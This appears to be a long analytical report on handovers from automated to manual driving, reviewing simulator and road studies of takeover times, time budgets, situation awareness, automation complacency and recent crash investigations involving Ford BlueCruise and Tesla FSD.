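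The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017) repeats Eriksson and Stanton's warning against designing routine handovers around data from emergencies. Swerving or braking hard is acceptable to prevent a crash, but not because an exit is near. The measured times suggest that a routine request should come well before the driver has to take over, which is usually possible because the car can use its map to predict the handover.

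### From the simulator to the motorway

People in a simulator know they can't be hurt, so they may respond more slowly than they would on a real road. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton tested this in *Transition to Manual* (2017) by repeating the simulator's unhurried takeovers on two English motorways. Twelve people drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on, while an iPad beside the instruments displayed the same takeover requests. A safety driver sat in the passenger seat.

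| Unhurried takeovers without another task | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 26 | 12 |
| Median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Fastest | 1.97 s | 1.21 s |
| Slowest | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

The motorway drivers were about 1.5 seconds faster than the simulator drivers. Real danger probably explains part of the gap, and Eriksson and colleagues think it explains most of it, because earlier comparisons of simulators with roads found similar differences for other tasks. But the motorway drivers also had other advantages. They had completed extra training for insurance purposes and were used to driver assistance. They could take over the Tesla by braking, steering or pushing a stalk beside the wheel, while the simulator drivers had to find a button on a tablet.

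Eriksson and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.97 between the times on the road and in the simulator, and take it as strong evidence that simulators are valid for this kind of research. But they sorted both sets of times from fastest to slowest before comparing them, and two sorted lists of reaction times will nearly always correlate strongly. The result shows that both sets have a similar shape, with many quick responses and a few very slow ones, but not that a phone or heavy traffic would slow drivers by the same amount in both places.

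Because Autopilot is a Level 2 system, the drivers on the motorway were still responsible for watching the road. Their median response time of about 3 seconds, with no emergency and no distraction, is therefore a doubtful guide to how quickly someone who has been watching a film in a Level 3 car would respond.

### Why professional test drivers are so fast

The largest collection of takeovers from real roads gives much shorter times. California used to require companies testing automated cars to report how long the human took to regain control each time the system disengaged, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019). *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi, 2019) analyses the state's data from 2014 to 2017. Liang and colleagues report that these data include 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers,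 whose individual averages range from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, which is close to the lower end because the manufacturers with the fastest drivers supplied most of the cases.

The rules required these drivers, unlike Level 3 users, to monitor the car at all times and be ready to take over immediately. They were professionals who expected the system to fail, and they had no other activity to interrupt, such as watching a film. They were often already looking at the problem when the request came.

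People driving ordinary cars take about a second to respond to a sudden event in traffic, according to Eriksson and colleagues. The test drivers' average of 1.14 seconds is almost the same, which suggests they were about as attentive as people who are driving. Google's test drivers averaged 0.84 seconds over 272 events. Some other companies reported only an upper limit, such as "less than one second", so the records also vary in precision.

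The road tests therefore show how quickly a supervising driver can respond, so a carmaker should not use them to justify a short time budget at Level 3. Zhang and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap among ordinary participants, who took an average of 2.14 seconds to respond in Level 2 experiments and 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above.

### The slowest drivers

Takeover times are right-skewed, meaning that a few are much longer than the rest. Every driver needs at least a fraction of a second to respond, but a driver can easily take ten seconds longer than usual. These slow responses pull the mean above the median. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12% higher in the 14 studies that reported both figures.

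The older readers in the experiment by Li and colleagues took an average of 4.33 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a symmetrical bell curve, about 1 driver in 1,000 would still not have responded after ten seconds, which is how long Drive Pilot waits before it begins its fallback stop. With a log-normal curve, which has a long right tail and is common for reaction times, the figure would be about 1 in 80. These calculations are illustrative, but they show why the tail matters, since the choice of curve changes *q* by a factor of 12 while the average and the spread stay the same.

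Even the log-normal curve may be too optimistic. Fitted to the middle half of the magazine readers' response times in Eriksson's thesis, it predicts a response of 21 seconds or more about once in 100,000 requests. One reader took that long in an experiment with only about 300 such requests.

The average takeover time gives some information about slow drivers. Across 397 sets of conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation, so conditions that slow the average driver usually also widen the spread. If using a tablet adds a second to the average, it probably adds more than a second for the slowest drivers. But Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from the most extreme responses, such as that of a driver asleep at the wheel, and that they cannot determine a safe time budget from their data.

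Researchers leave drivers who don't respond before the simulated crash out of the average, because those drivers have no takeover time. If 19 drivers respond in 3 seconds on average and a twentieth keeps reading until the car hits the obstacle, the published average is still 3 seconds. A short time budget also hides slow drivers, because an experiment that ends after 7 seconds can't record an 8-second response.

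Small studies can also miss these failures. Many of the studies had about 20 participants. If 1 driver in 100 fails to respond in time, and each participant gets one request, about four in five studies of that size will record no failures. Pooling the studies would help if researchers published every individual response, including the failures, and Zhang and colleagues ask them to release the time for each takeover. A carmaker that wants to claim a *q* of 0.01 needs such records from hundreds of ordinary drivers, most of whom did not expect the request.

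## How much lead time is enough

Experimenters most often give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over, according to Liang and colleagues. In simulators, people with that much time usually steer or brake after about three seconds and get past the obstacle. Before choosing a time budget, a carmaker also has to know whether those drivers understood the surrounding traffic when they steered, and what happens to the one driver in a hundred who is much slower than the rest.

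### Holding the wheel and knowing the road

In *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, Wintersberger, Green and Riener divide a handover into two stages. A "sufficient" handover ends when the driver is physically able to steer and control the speed. A "full" handover ends when she also knows what the traffic is doing and is fit to drive in it. Takeover time covers roughly the first stage, so the takeover buffer has to cover whatever remains of the second. Few studies measure the second stage, partly because its end is hard to detect. Wintersberger and his co-authors suggest checking whether the driver has looked at the road and the mirrors, or whether the car is holding a steady course and speed.

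An early experiment shows how far apart the two stages can be. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, put 32 BMW employees in a simulator that drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while they worked on a visually demanding task. After about 14 minutes, the system issued a takeover request just as the vehicle ahead swerved aside to reveal a crash in their lane. Half the participants were then 5 seconds from the crash, and the other half were 7 seconds away. For comparison, another 17 people drove the same road themselves and received no warning. The analysis included 28 of the 32 participants in the automated drive and 13 of the 17 who drove themselves.

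Drivers given 7 seconds of warning made their first deliberate input 0.8 seconds later than those given 5, which left them 1.2 seconds more to act. Three of the 15 drivers in the 5-second group could not cope in the time and stopped needlessly or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder for a car in the blind spot. This mistake did no harm in the simulator because the researchers had kept the middle lane empty, but they write that the risk of a collision would have been high if another car had been there.

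The distracted drivers also handled the car more roughly than people who had been driving all along. Their peak acceleration averaged 0.69 g with 5 seconds of warning and 0.58 g with 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The people who had been driving all along averaged 0.29 g and 0.18 g.

Lack of time doesn't fully explain why the distracted drivers manoeuvred so roughly. Those given 7 seconds of warning had about 4.1 seconds left before reaching the crash when they made their first input. People who had been driving all along and saw the crash 5 seconds ahead had only about 3.8 seconds left, yet they manoeuvred half as hard. They presumably already knew what was beside and behind them. There were only five of these drivers, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but it suggests that drivers need time to look around as well as to steer.

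### From two seconds to a minute

Two seconds is too short. In *Emergency, Automation Off*, Mok and colleagues (2015) had 30 people watch a video in a simulator until the automation cut out 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a hazard. Few of the drivers with 2 seconds got past the hazard safely, while most of those with 5 or 8 seconds did.

In a companion experiment, 27 drivers who had no video to watch were traveling at 45 mph when they came to a bend where cones closed one lane. Three of the nine drivers given 2 seconds of warning went out of the open lane, but none of the 18 given 5 or 8 seconds did. Those given 8 seconds felt much more comfortable than those given 5, although their steering was not measurably steadier.

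In both experiments, the car stopped steering as soon as the alert began, whereas a Level 3 car and Gold's simulator keep steering past that point. A 5-second budget should therefore be somewhat more forgiving in a Level 3 car than in these experiments.

Wan and Wu (2018) tested the widest range, with time budgets of 3, 6, 10, 15, 30 and 60 seconds. According to the review by Liang and colleagues, takeover times were only about 2 to 3 seconds, and Wan and Wu judged 10 seconds acceptable because they wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe. Budgets longer than 10 seconds did not make takeovers significantly safer. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* also reports safer takeovers with 10 to 60 seconds, probably based on the same experiment.

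Wu and colleagues (2024) compared lead times of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds at 60 km/h and favoured 15. Average takeover times were at most 3.5 seconds, and drivers given 15 seconds had about 12 left after their first input. The paper is about drivers' trust in the system, and 15 seconds may be more than safety alone requires at that speed.

Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, from Chalmers University and Volvo Cars, included a request issued 18 seconds before a possible collision and concluded that earlier requests lead to safer responses. Yin and Pan (2020) found that older people preferred a lead time of 45 seconds to one of 15.

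The researchers measured different things, so these results conflict less than they seem to. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* summarises an experiment by Sanghavi and colleagues in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds of warning, but most safely and with the least effort with 7. Shi and colleagues got the best reactions overall with 6 seconds. Tan and Zhang found that drivers needed 16 to 30 seconds to understand the situation best. A carmaker that wants drivers to take the wheel quickly can give 3 seconds of warning, but may need to give about 16 if it wants them to know what is behind them.

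### What the recommendations add up to

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and tabulated the time budgets that researchers recommend, which range from 5 to 15 seconds and average about 8.7 seconds. Drivers in the experiments took over in 2.65 seconds on average, so the recommended budgets would leave them an average takeover buffer of 6.00 seconds.

These averages come from ten experiments, not all 100 articles. The 15 seconds favoured by Wu and colleagues affects them greatly. Without that experiment, the average buffer falls to 5.3 seconds.

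The recommendations also depend on which time budgets the researchers tested. Of the 11 experiments in the table, eight led to a recommendation of the longest budget tested, or a longer one. For example, researchers who compared 4 and 7 seconds recommended 7, and those who compared 4 and 8 recommended 8. These results show that more time helped within the range tested, but not that 7 or 8 seconds is enough. Only three experiments, including Wan and Wu's, led to a recommendation below the longest budget tested, so there is little direct evidence of when extra time stops helping.

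Liang and colleagues nevertheless argue that a budget can be too long. In their inverted-U curve, outcomes improve as the budget grows beyond the takeover time, peak, and then slowly get worse. The curve is a qualitative sketch, not a fit to data. Its vertical axis combines safety with comfort and efficiency, and they expect safety to stay high beyond the peak. Most of the decline comes from drivers' annoyance at stopping what they are doing before they have to.

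The safety argument against long budgets is narrower. Huang and Pitts (2022) warn that a driver who gets a request very early, looks up and sees a clear road may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. A car can reduce this risk by showing the reason for the request and repeating it. Neither measure helps when a request comes too late, so a request that comes several seconds too early seems a much smaller mistake.

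### How long awareness takes to return

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured how quickly people take in the traffic around them. Thirty-four people aged 20 to 31 watched animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from the driver's seat with the mirrors visible. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. After each clip, they placed the other cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was going faster or slower than their own.

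The viewers judged the number and position of the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds. Their judgement of relative speed was still improving at 20 seconds. In a pilot test, seven other people pressed a key once they felt they could safely take over, and 12 seconds was generally enough for them.

The 20-second figure probably overstates what a driver needs. Every car in the clips was travelling within 9 km/h of the viewer's own speed, and differences that small are hard to see and seldom urgent. A driver also doesn't have to remember where six cars are to change lanes. On the other hand, these viewers were young, were looking at the road from the start, and didn't have to turn their attention from a film or control a car.

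Drivers may need less time to spot a hazard than to work out where the other vehicles are. Samuel and colleagues (2016), whose work Lu and colleagues summarise, gave drivers in a simulator 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds of lead time. The drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as they did when driving themselves. A report from SWOV (2015), the Dutch road safety institute, gives a lower figure. People watching interrupted video clips looked at fewer hidden hazards than usual when the clip resumed 2 seconds before the hazard, but not when it resumed 4 or 6 seconds before. The figure may be lower because a break in a short clip disrupts attention less than a long spell of automated driving.

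Drivers take longest to regain steady steering. Lu and colleagues cite simulator research by Merat and colleagues (2014) and Desmond and colleagues (1998) suggesting that control may take up to 20 or 40 seconds to stabilise fully. Schwarz's paper also gives a figure of 40 seconds.

Not every takeover request has to come 40 seconds ahead. A car that drifts slightly within its lane on a straight, quiet road is in little danger while its driver settles down. The lead time needed depends on the first thing the driver has to do. To brake behind a slowing queue, she needs to see the queue, but to move into a gap between two lorries, she needs to know where they are and how fast they are closing. Evidence from Lu and colleagues suggests that this takes closer to ten seconds than five.

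The car could also make the transition less abrupt. In most experiments, it gives up control all at once. Wintersberger and colleagues suggest trying a gradual or delayed transfer, for example when the request comes in the middle of a manoeuvre. If the car kept helping with the steering after the driver's first input, it might reduce the risk while the driver is still unsteady, provided its sensors still worked.

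### How many drivers a budget leaves behind

A designer who knew how takeover times were distributed could choose a time budget by deciding how many drivers she would accept taking over too late. Suppose, for illustration, that takeover times are log-normally distributed with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. The mean is close to the average across the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled.

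With a log-normal curve, the natural logarithm of the takeover time follows an ordinary bell curve, here with a mean of 0.987 and a standard deviation of 0.472. The share of drivers who take longer than *t* seconds is therefore the share of a bell curve that lies more than *z* standard deviations above its mean, where:

*z* = (ln *t* − 0.987) ÷ 0.472

For a 10-second budget, *z* is 2.78, and 0.27% of the curve lies beyond it. The table gives this share for four budgets. In the last column, drivers count as late if they respond with less than 4 seconds left. Li and colleagues (2021) tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds. According to the review by Liang and colleagues, 4 seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions within a preset limit.

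| Time budget | Drivers who have not responded when it ends | Drivers who respond with less than 4 seconds left, or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 2.1%, or 1 in 47 | 41% |
| 10 seconds | 0.27%, or 1 in 370 | 4.4%, or 1 in 23 |
| 12 seconds | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 | 1.0%, or 1 in 96 |
| 15 seconds | 0.013%, or 1 in 7,400 | 0.14%, or 1 in 700 |

The UN rules use a lead time of ten seconds. This is too short for about 1 driver in 23 if drivers need 4 seconds to act after touching the wheel, though it looks generous if they only have to touch it.

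The table also gives a rough estimate of the time budget needed for a given *q*, the chance in the reliability formula that the driver has not taken over in time. If "in time" means with 4 seconds to spare, a *q* of 0.01 requires a budget of about 12 seconds on these assumptions, or 400 metres of road at 120 km/h. The more cautious value of 0.1 requires about 9 seconds. With the review's average buffer of 6 seconds instead of 4, the budgets become 14 and 11 seconds.

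Some late drivers still brake in time, and the car may manage a fallback stop, so a late response does not always lead to a crash. But the calculation is optimistic in another respect, because small changes to the curve have large effects on its tail. If the standard deviation is 2 seconds instead of 1.5, with the same mean, the share of drivers who have not responded after 10 seconds rises fourfold, to 1.1%. The share after 15 seconds rises more than elevenfold. An engineer would need very good data to tell the two curves apart, because most drivers respond within a few seconds under either one.

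### What a few dozen drivers can show

Like the studies of takeover time, most experiments that varied the time budget are far too small to test such figures. At a failure rate of 1 in 370, an experiment with 30 drivers has a 92% chance of recording no failures.

By a statistical rule of thumb, if none of *n* independent trials fails, the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. For 30 drivers, the limit is about 10%. In the closed-lane experiment, none of the nine drivers given 5 seconds' warning left the open lane, which is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 28%.

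To show that no more than 0.27% of drivers are too slow, researchers would need to test about 1,100 drivers with no failures. For the 0.013% in the last row of the table, they would need about 22,000. If one driver failed, they would need more.

Some recent experiments are smaller than the old ones. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the smell of peppermint helps as an extra cue. They planned 54 takeovers with 18 people, but technical interruptions left only 33 takeovers. They treat their results as a source of hypotheses and do not rank the timings, which seems right for such a small sample.

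Researchers can get larger samples by pooling experiments. *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* uses 753 takeovers to predict the probability of a crash from the time budget, traffic, the driver's age and other factors. Such a model can be useful for short budgets, where crashes are common. But if 0.27% of responses were very late, 753 takeovers would include about two of them, so any estimate of the tail would depend mainly on the curve the modellers chose.

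Testing the same drivers repeatedly adds less information than it seems to, because they come to expect the takeover request and a driver who is slow once is likely to be slow again. Researchers can use a hundred takeovers by ten drivers to learn about those drivers' habits, but not to estimate how often a much slower person will be driving.

Small experiments are still useful for comparing time budgets. A dozen drivers per group is enough to show that 2 seconds is far too short and that people brake less violently with more time, but not that a particular budget is safe enough for a fleet in which thousands of people get a request every day. Wintersberger and colleagues similarly say that the maximum time, or a high percentile, may matter more for safety than the mean.

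### A fixed budget or one that adapts

Because drivers and situations vary so much, Liang and colleagues recommend in their review that the car adjust the time budget for each takeover, based on a prediction for that driver in that traffic. They tested the idea in a simulator study, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), in which 57 people aged 18 to 72 each took over nine times at 100 km/h. The drivers had to pass a crash that blocked the lane ahead. Traffic varied from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre, and the drivers did a memory task of varying difficulty until the takeover request came.

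Nobody crashed in 513 takeovers, each with a time budget of 7 seconds. But these came from only 57 people, who had all practised for ten minutes and who got each request within a minute of switching the automation on. Heavier traffic worsened all six of the study's measures. Drivers braked and steered harder, came closer to a collision, felt less safe and less satisfied, and wanted more time. The memory task had weaker effects and did not change how hard they braked or steered.

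Drivers did best with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds, and the results for 5 and 6 were almost the same. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a point beyond which more time adds little, but the experiment can't really show that. Because the budget was fixed at 7 seconds, a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds means that the driver responded within 1 to 2 seconds. The comparison is therefore between quick and slow responders, who may differ in skill and attention as well as in the time they had left. The apparent levelling-off is also at the edge of the data, since no driver could have a buffer longer than 7 seconds.

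The researchers also asked the drivers how much time they would have liked. Their answers fit a straight line:

preferred time budget = 6.14 + 0.86 × takeover time

A driver who took 2 seconds to respond wanted about 7.9 seconds of warning in all, and one who took 5 wanted about 10.4. Under a simple rule derived from these preferences, the car adds a buffer of 6.35 seconds to the takeover time it predicts if that time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer.

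The rule came closer to the drivers' stated preferences than the fixed budget of 7 seconds, with an average error 13% smaller. This is weak support for adapting the budget, because the drivers generally wanted more than 7 seconds and a fixed budget of 9 might have done as well. The test also used the same drivers whose preferences had produced the rule, and nobody experienced a budget that adapted. Oddly, the rule gives 9.35 seconds to a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds, but only 8.40 to a slightly slower driver with a predicted time of 3.1.

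The 2025 paper describes the experiment by Li and colleagues differently from the review. According to the 2025 paper, every takeover succeeded with all four buffers, and drivers liked 4 seconds best. If that is correct, the 4 seconds in the table above may reflect comfort as much as safety.

The case for adaptive budgets depends on how well a car can predict its driver. Suppose, again for illustration, that its predictions have a standard error of 1 second and are as often too high as too low. If the car adds a 4-second buffer, half the drivers will have less than 4 seconds left, because half are slower than predicted. To reduce that share to 1 in 100, it has to add another 2.3 seconds. The average budget is then 3 + 4 + 2.3, or 9.3 seconds, which is 2.7 seconds shorter than the 12-second fixed budget that protects the same share of drivers.

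That saving is mostly a convenience for the average driver, who can watch her film for a few seconds longer. The slow driver still needs 12 seconds or more, so the car has to foresee problems just as early. Knowing that a driver needs 12 seconds doesn't help if the car detects the roadworks only 8 seconds ahead. According to the paper, the method suits situations that are not urgent. In an emergency, the car has to issue the request at once.

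Predicting a driver's takeover time is more useful before a problem appears, because a car that judges its driver to be slow could then drive more slowly, keep a larger gap or stop the driver's film, so that a normal request would leave enough time. The review rates sensors in the steering wheel and pedals as well-validated predictors of takeover time, while gaze-tracking cameras and heart-rate monitors are at an earlier stage. Since an error in these predictions matters most when it shortens the warning time, it seems safer to set a fixed minimum and let the car only add to it.

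Speed is easier to allow for than the driver's state because the car always measures it. The review cites Tanshi and Söffker (2022), who found that 7 seconds of warning was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. Varying the warning time by driver also complicates liability. If a car gives one driver 12 seconds and another 8, and the second one crashes, a court may ask why the software predicted that she would react quickly. Liang and colleagues note in the review that such disputes would depend heavily on the car's recorded data.

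For planned handovers, the car can avoid the choice by warning in stages. *When there is no rush to take over* describes an experiment with 32 people approaching motorway exits, in which some got information first, then a warning and finally a command to take over. In an experiment by J. Zhang and others, which Liang and colleagues describe in their 2025 paper, drivers did well when the second warning came 7 seconds after the first, but with a 9-second gap they paid more attention to what they had been doing before. This is some of the most direct evidence that drivers can waste extra time.

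Drivers who have been asleep need much more time. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulator study in which researchers let people sleep in a reclined seat, then raised the seat when it was time to take over and gave them 30 seconds. A Level 3 user has to stay awake, so a maker should not have to plan for this case, but it shows how much warning researchers think a driver needs after sleeping.

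Cars on the road can give much less warning than any of these lead times. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes real-vehicle tests in which two cars reached the limits of their steering systems and issued takeover requests 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they left the lane. An average driver in the experiments would not have touched the controls until about two seconds after that. In a Level 3 car, both cases would count as unwarned failures.

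## Why a more reliable car can make a worse backup of its driver

With better software, a car meets fewer situations it cannot handle. Deaths would fall in proportion if drivers went on responding as well as before. But a driver who has to take over once a year probably does so more slowly and clumsily than one who has to every day.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. She wrote that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. An operator who used to run the plant all day now steps in only when something has gone wrong.

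### From the control room to the car

Experienced operators change a process with a few well-judged adjustments, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. Bainbridge argued that skilled operators who only watch the machine slip back towards the beginner's level, and then have to take over just when the job needs more skill than usual. They also need time to work out what the process is doing. Operators about to run a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early for this, whereas a driver who has been watching a film may get ten seconds' warning.

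Asking people to keep watching doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cited research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the watching, and asked who would notice if the alarm failed. The driver of a Level 2 car has the job that Bainbridge thought humanly impossible. In a Level 3 car, the takeover request is the alarm, and an unwarned failure is one for which it doesn't sound.

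After months without trouble, a driver would come to trust the system and spend longer with her mind elsewhere. When the system finally met something it could not handle, she would notice late, wait for the car to act, or grab the wheel without knowing what was beside her. Bainbridge thought that the most successful systems might therefore need the most operator training, but a car owner has no employer to provide it.

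Unlike a plant operator, someone who uses a Level 3 system only in motorway jams still drives herself everywhere else, so she keeps her basic skills. She will get less practice as carmakers extend the system's operating domain.

### Watching the obstacle and hitting it

Trust in a car's automation can lead drivers to crash even when they are paying attention. The best evidence comes from three experiments on a test track near Gothenburg, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), in which 106 people supervised a car that drove almost perfectly. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Of the 76 drivers in two of the experiments, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. With a sample of that size, the true share could be from about 19% to 39%.

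Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed video of those 76 drives. A safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation, at up to 70 km/h. The object came into view when it was 11 seconds away, disappeared behind the other vehicle, and reappeared when it was about 3 seconds away. The car neither braked nor gave a warning. The researchers had told the drivers beforehand that they might have to steer round objects in the lane. Even so, about a third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked.

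| Group | Drivers | Crashed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to keep their hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Could take their hands off | 46 | 12 | 26% |
| Met a stationary car (an inflatable dummy) | 30 | 8 | 27% |
| Met a rubbish bag | 46 | 13 | 28% |
| High trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 | 46% |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 | 0% |

Trust made a very large difference, while having to hold the wheel made no clear difference. The drivers rated their trust after the event, so the outcome may have influenced their answers. Still, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

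For a driver who is supervising, this 28% is an estimate of the formula's *u*, the chance that nobody rescues an unwarned failure. Reid and his co-authors assumed 40% in their satellite navigation calculation, which looks reasonable by comparison. Pipkorn and colleagues expect that drivers would have responded earlier with a warning, but they did not test one.

### Rare failures and slow drivers

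All the drivers in the Gothenburg study had the same 30 minutes of faultless automation, so the study did not directly test Bainbridge's argument. A direct test would vary how often the automation failed and compare the drivers' responses. The closest evidence is an experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and others, which Pipkorn and colleagues summarise. Some drivers used adaptive cruise control, which normally brakes for the car ahead, and others used ordinary cruise control, which never does. When the adaptive system failed without warning, its users braked later than the drivers with ordinary cruise control.

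Drivers seem to get better at taking over after repeated failures, which fits the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, where second takeovers were faster. Louw et al. (2016) found that drivers' attention adapted over repeated events. They used fog on the simulator screen and extra tasks to cut 75 drivers off from the road to different degrees. The groups differed in where they looked, but these differences disappeared within a second, and the groups' crash outcomes did not differ.

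That last result counts against the simplest version of the argument, that any time spent looking away from the road makes a driver worse. It is compatible with the Gothenburg result, in which the drivers who crashed were looking at the road but expected the car to deal with the object. Looking away may also affect driving in ways that don't show up in crash counts. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers steered less steadily around an obstacle after the car had been steering automatically than when they had been driving all along.

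An hour-long experiment can't reproduce the trust that builds up over a year of faultless automated driving, so the effect could be larger in owners than in these volunteers.

### How much of the gain drivers lose

Suppose a supervised car fails 100 times per million hours and its drivers miss 10% of the failures, causing 10 crashes. New software cuts failures tenfold, to 10 per million hours, but the drivers now miss 50% of them, so crashes fall only by half, to 5.

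Crashes would increase if the share of failures that drivers miss rose by a larger factor than the number of failures fell. If the new software only halved the failures, to 50 per million hours, and the share missed rose from 10% to 28%, there would be 14 crashes per million hours instead of 10.

But the share of failures that drivers miss can't exceed 100%. If they already miss 28%, that share can grow at most 3.6-fold, so software that cuts the failure rate by more than that factor must reduce crashes per hour. The risk of a net increase in crashes is therefore greatest when a maker slightly improves a system whose failures drivers are still good at catching.

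In the Level 3 worked case, drivers never prevent a crash after an unwarned failure, so only their response to takeover requests can get worse. If situations needing the driver become ten times rarer, but drivers become five times as likely to respond too late and five times as likely to take over badly, deaths fall by about half with perfect warning coverage. With 99% coverage they fall by 84%, because most of the deaths come from unwarned failures, where worse driver responses make no difference. Bainbridge's problem therefore matters most in cars that almost always warn the driver.

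There is some evidence that better software has not increased harm so far. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dossier for European regulators, covers Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the company's Level 2 system. It reports that collision rates on non-highway roads fell between 2024 and 2025, as new software arrived and annual mileage grew about 4.5-fold. If drivers became less attentive over that year, the effect was too small to cancel the improvement on those roads.

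### Tired and sleeping drivers

Tesla reports fewer signs of fatigue in drivers using FSD, although watching a machine that hardly ever fails is dull and might be expected to make them drowsy. Its cabin cameras detected 0.44 signs of fatigue per 1,000 highway miles with FSD on and 1.34 in Teslas that people were driving themselves. The benefit may be real, since steering for hours is tiring and the system also warns drivers who look away. But Tesla doesn't control for the time of day in its fleet comparisons. If people use FSD more in the daytime and drive themselves home late at night, the cameras would detect less fatigue with FSD on even if the system had no effect on it.

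Sleep is a bigger danger at Level 3, where the driver has permission to stop watching. Researchers gave people waking from sleep 30 seconds, three times as long as Drive Pilot waits. If 1 request in 100 reached a driver who was asleep and didn't wake in time, that alone would roughly double the *q* of 0.01 in the worked case.

### What American investigators found

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined two crashes of Ford cars using BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), both cars hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph at night, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered. Three people died. In both cases, a vehicle ahead had swerved round the obstruction moments earlier, much as on the test track.

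The board blamed both crashes partly on overreliance on the automation. In San Antonio, the car's infotainment system had also distracted the driver. In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired, had probably been using a phone, and was travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone. An impaired driver might have crashed even without automation.

Tesla's system has drawn two federal investigations. For one, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect that its view was impaired, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis found that a later software update might have affected three of the nine. The other investigation, into traffic violations, began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according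 to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025). In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light, which a supervising driver could presumably have seen.

These cases cannot give a rate, because investigators start from crashes and have no count of the failures that drivers caught. Public records don't provide that count either. Federal filings report Autopilot or FSD as engaged in three further fatal crashes, but Hill and Parkinson (2026) point out in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that the public versions are redacted.

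### Cameras and practice

Carmakers usually respond to inattention with a camera that watches the driver. This helps somewhat, but a camera can't detect whether she expects the car to brake, only where she is looking. In Gothenburg, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but more than a quarter of them still crashed. Tesla treats it as a sign of attentiveness that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes under FSD came within seven seconds of a warning to the driver, but that figure has the same limitation.

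Ford's camera system had simpler faults. The NTSB found that a brief glance at the road reset its timer, so a driver could look away repeatedly without an alert. The system also could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in front of the road.

A better monitor would assess the pattern of the driver's glances over a longer period, as the NTSB recommends. The Gothenburg data support this, because 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. Some had also been slow to respond to reminders. Monitoring is easier in a Level 3 car, which doesn't have to detect whether the driver is paying attention to the road.

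Practice is the other remedy. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or train on a simulator. A car could prompt its driver to practice taking over on an empty road. She warned against artificially making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Announcing that a takeover is an exercise avoids that problem.

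However, each practice takeover puts a distracted person in charge of a moving car. In the worked case with 99% coverage, the car meets a situation that requires a takeover every 1,200 hours, and even perfect responses to its requests would prevent only a sixth of the deaths. If the car ran an exercise every 40 hours, drivers would face 30 exercises for each real situation. Assuming that a failed exercise is as deadly as a failed real takeover, practice would save lives only if fewer than about 1 in 15,000 exercises went wrong. That may be possible if the car can take control back at once. Routine handovers at motorway exits already give drivers some practice at no extra risk, though not in swerving round an obstacle.

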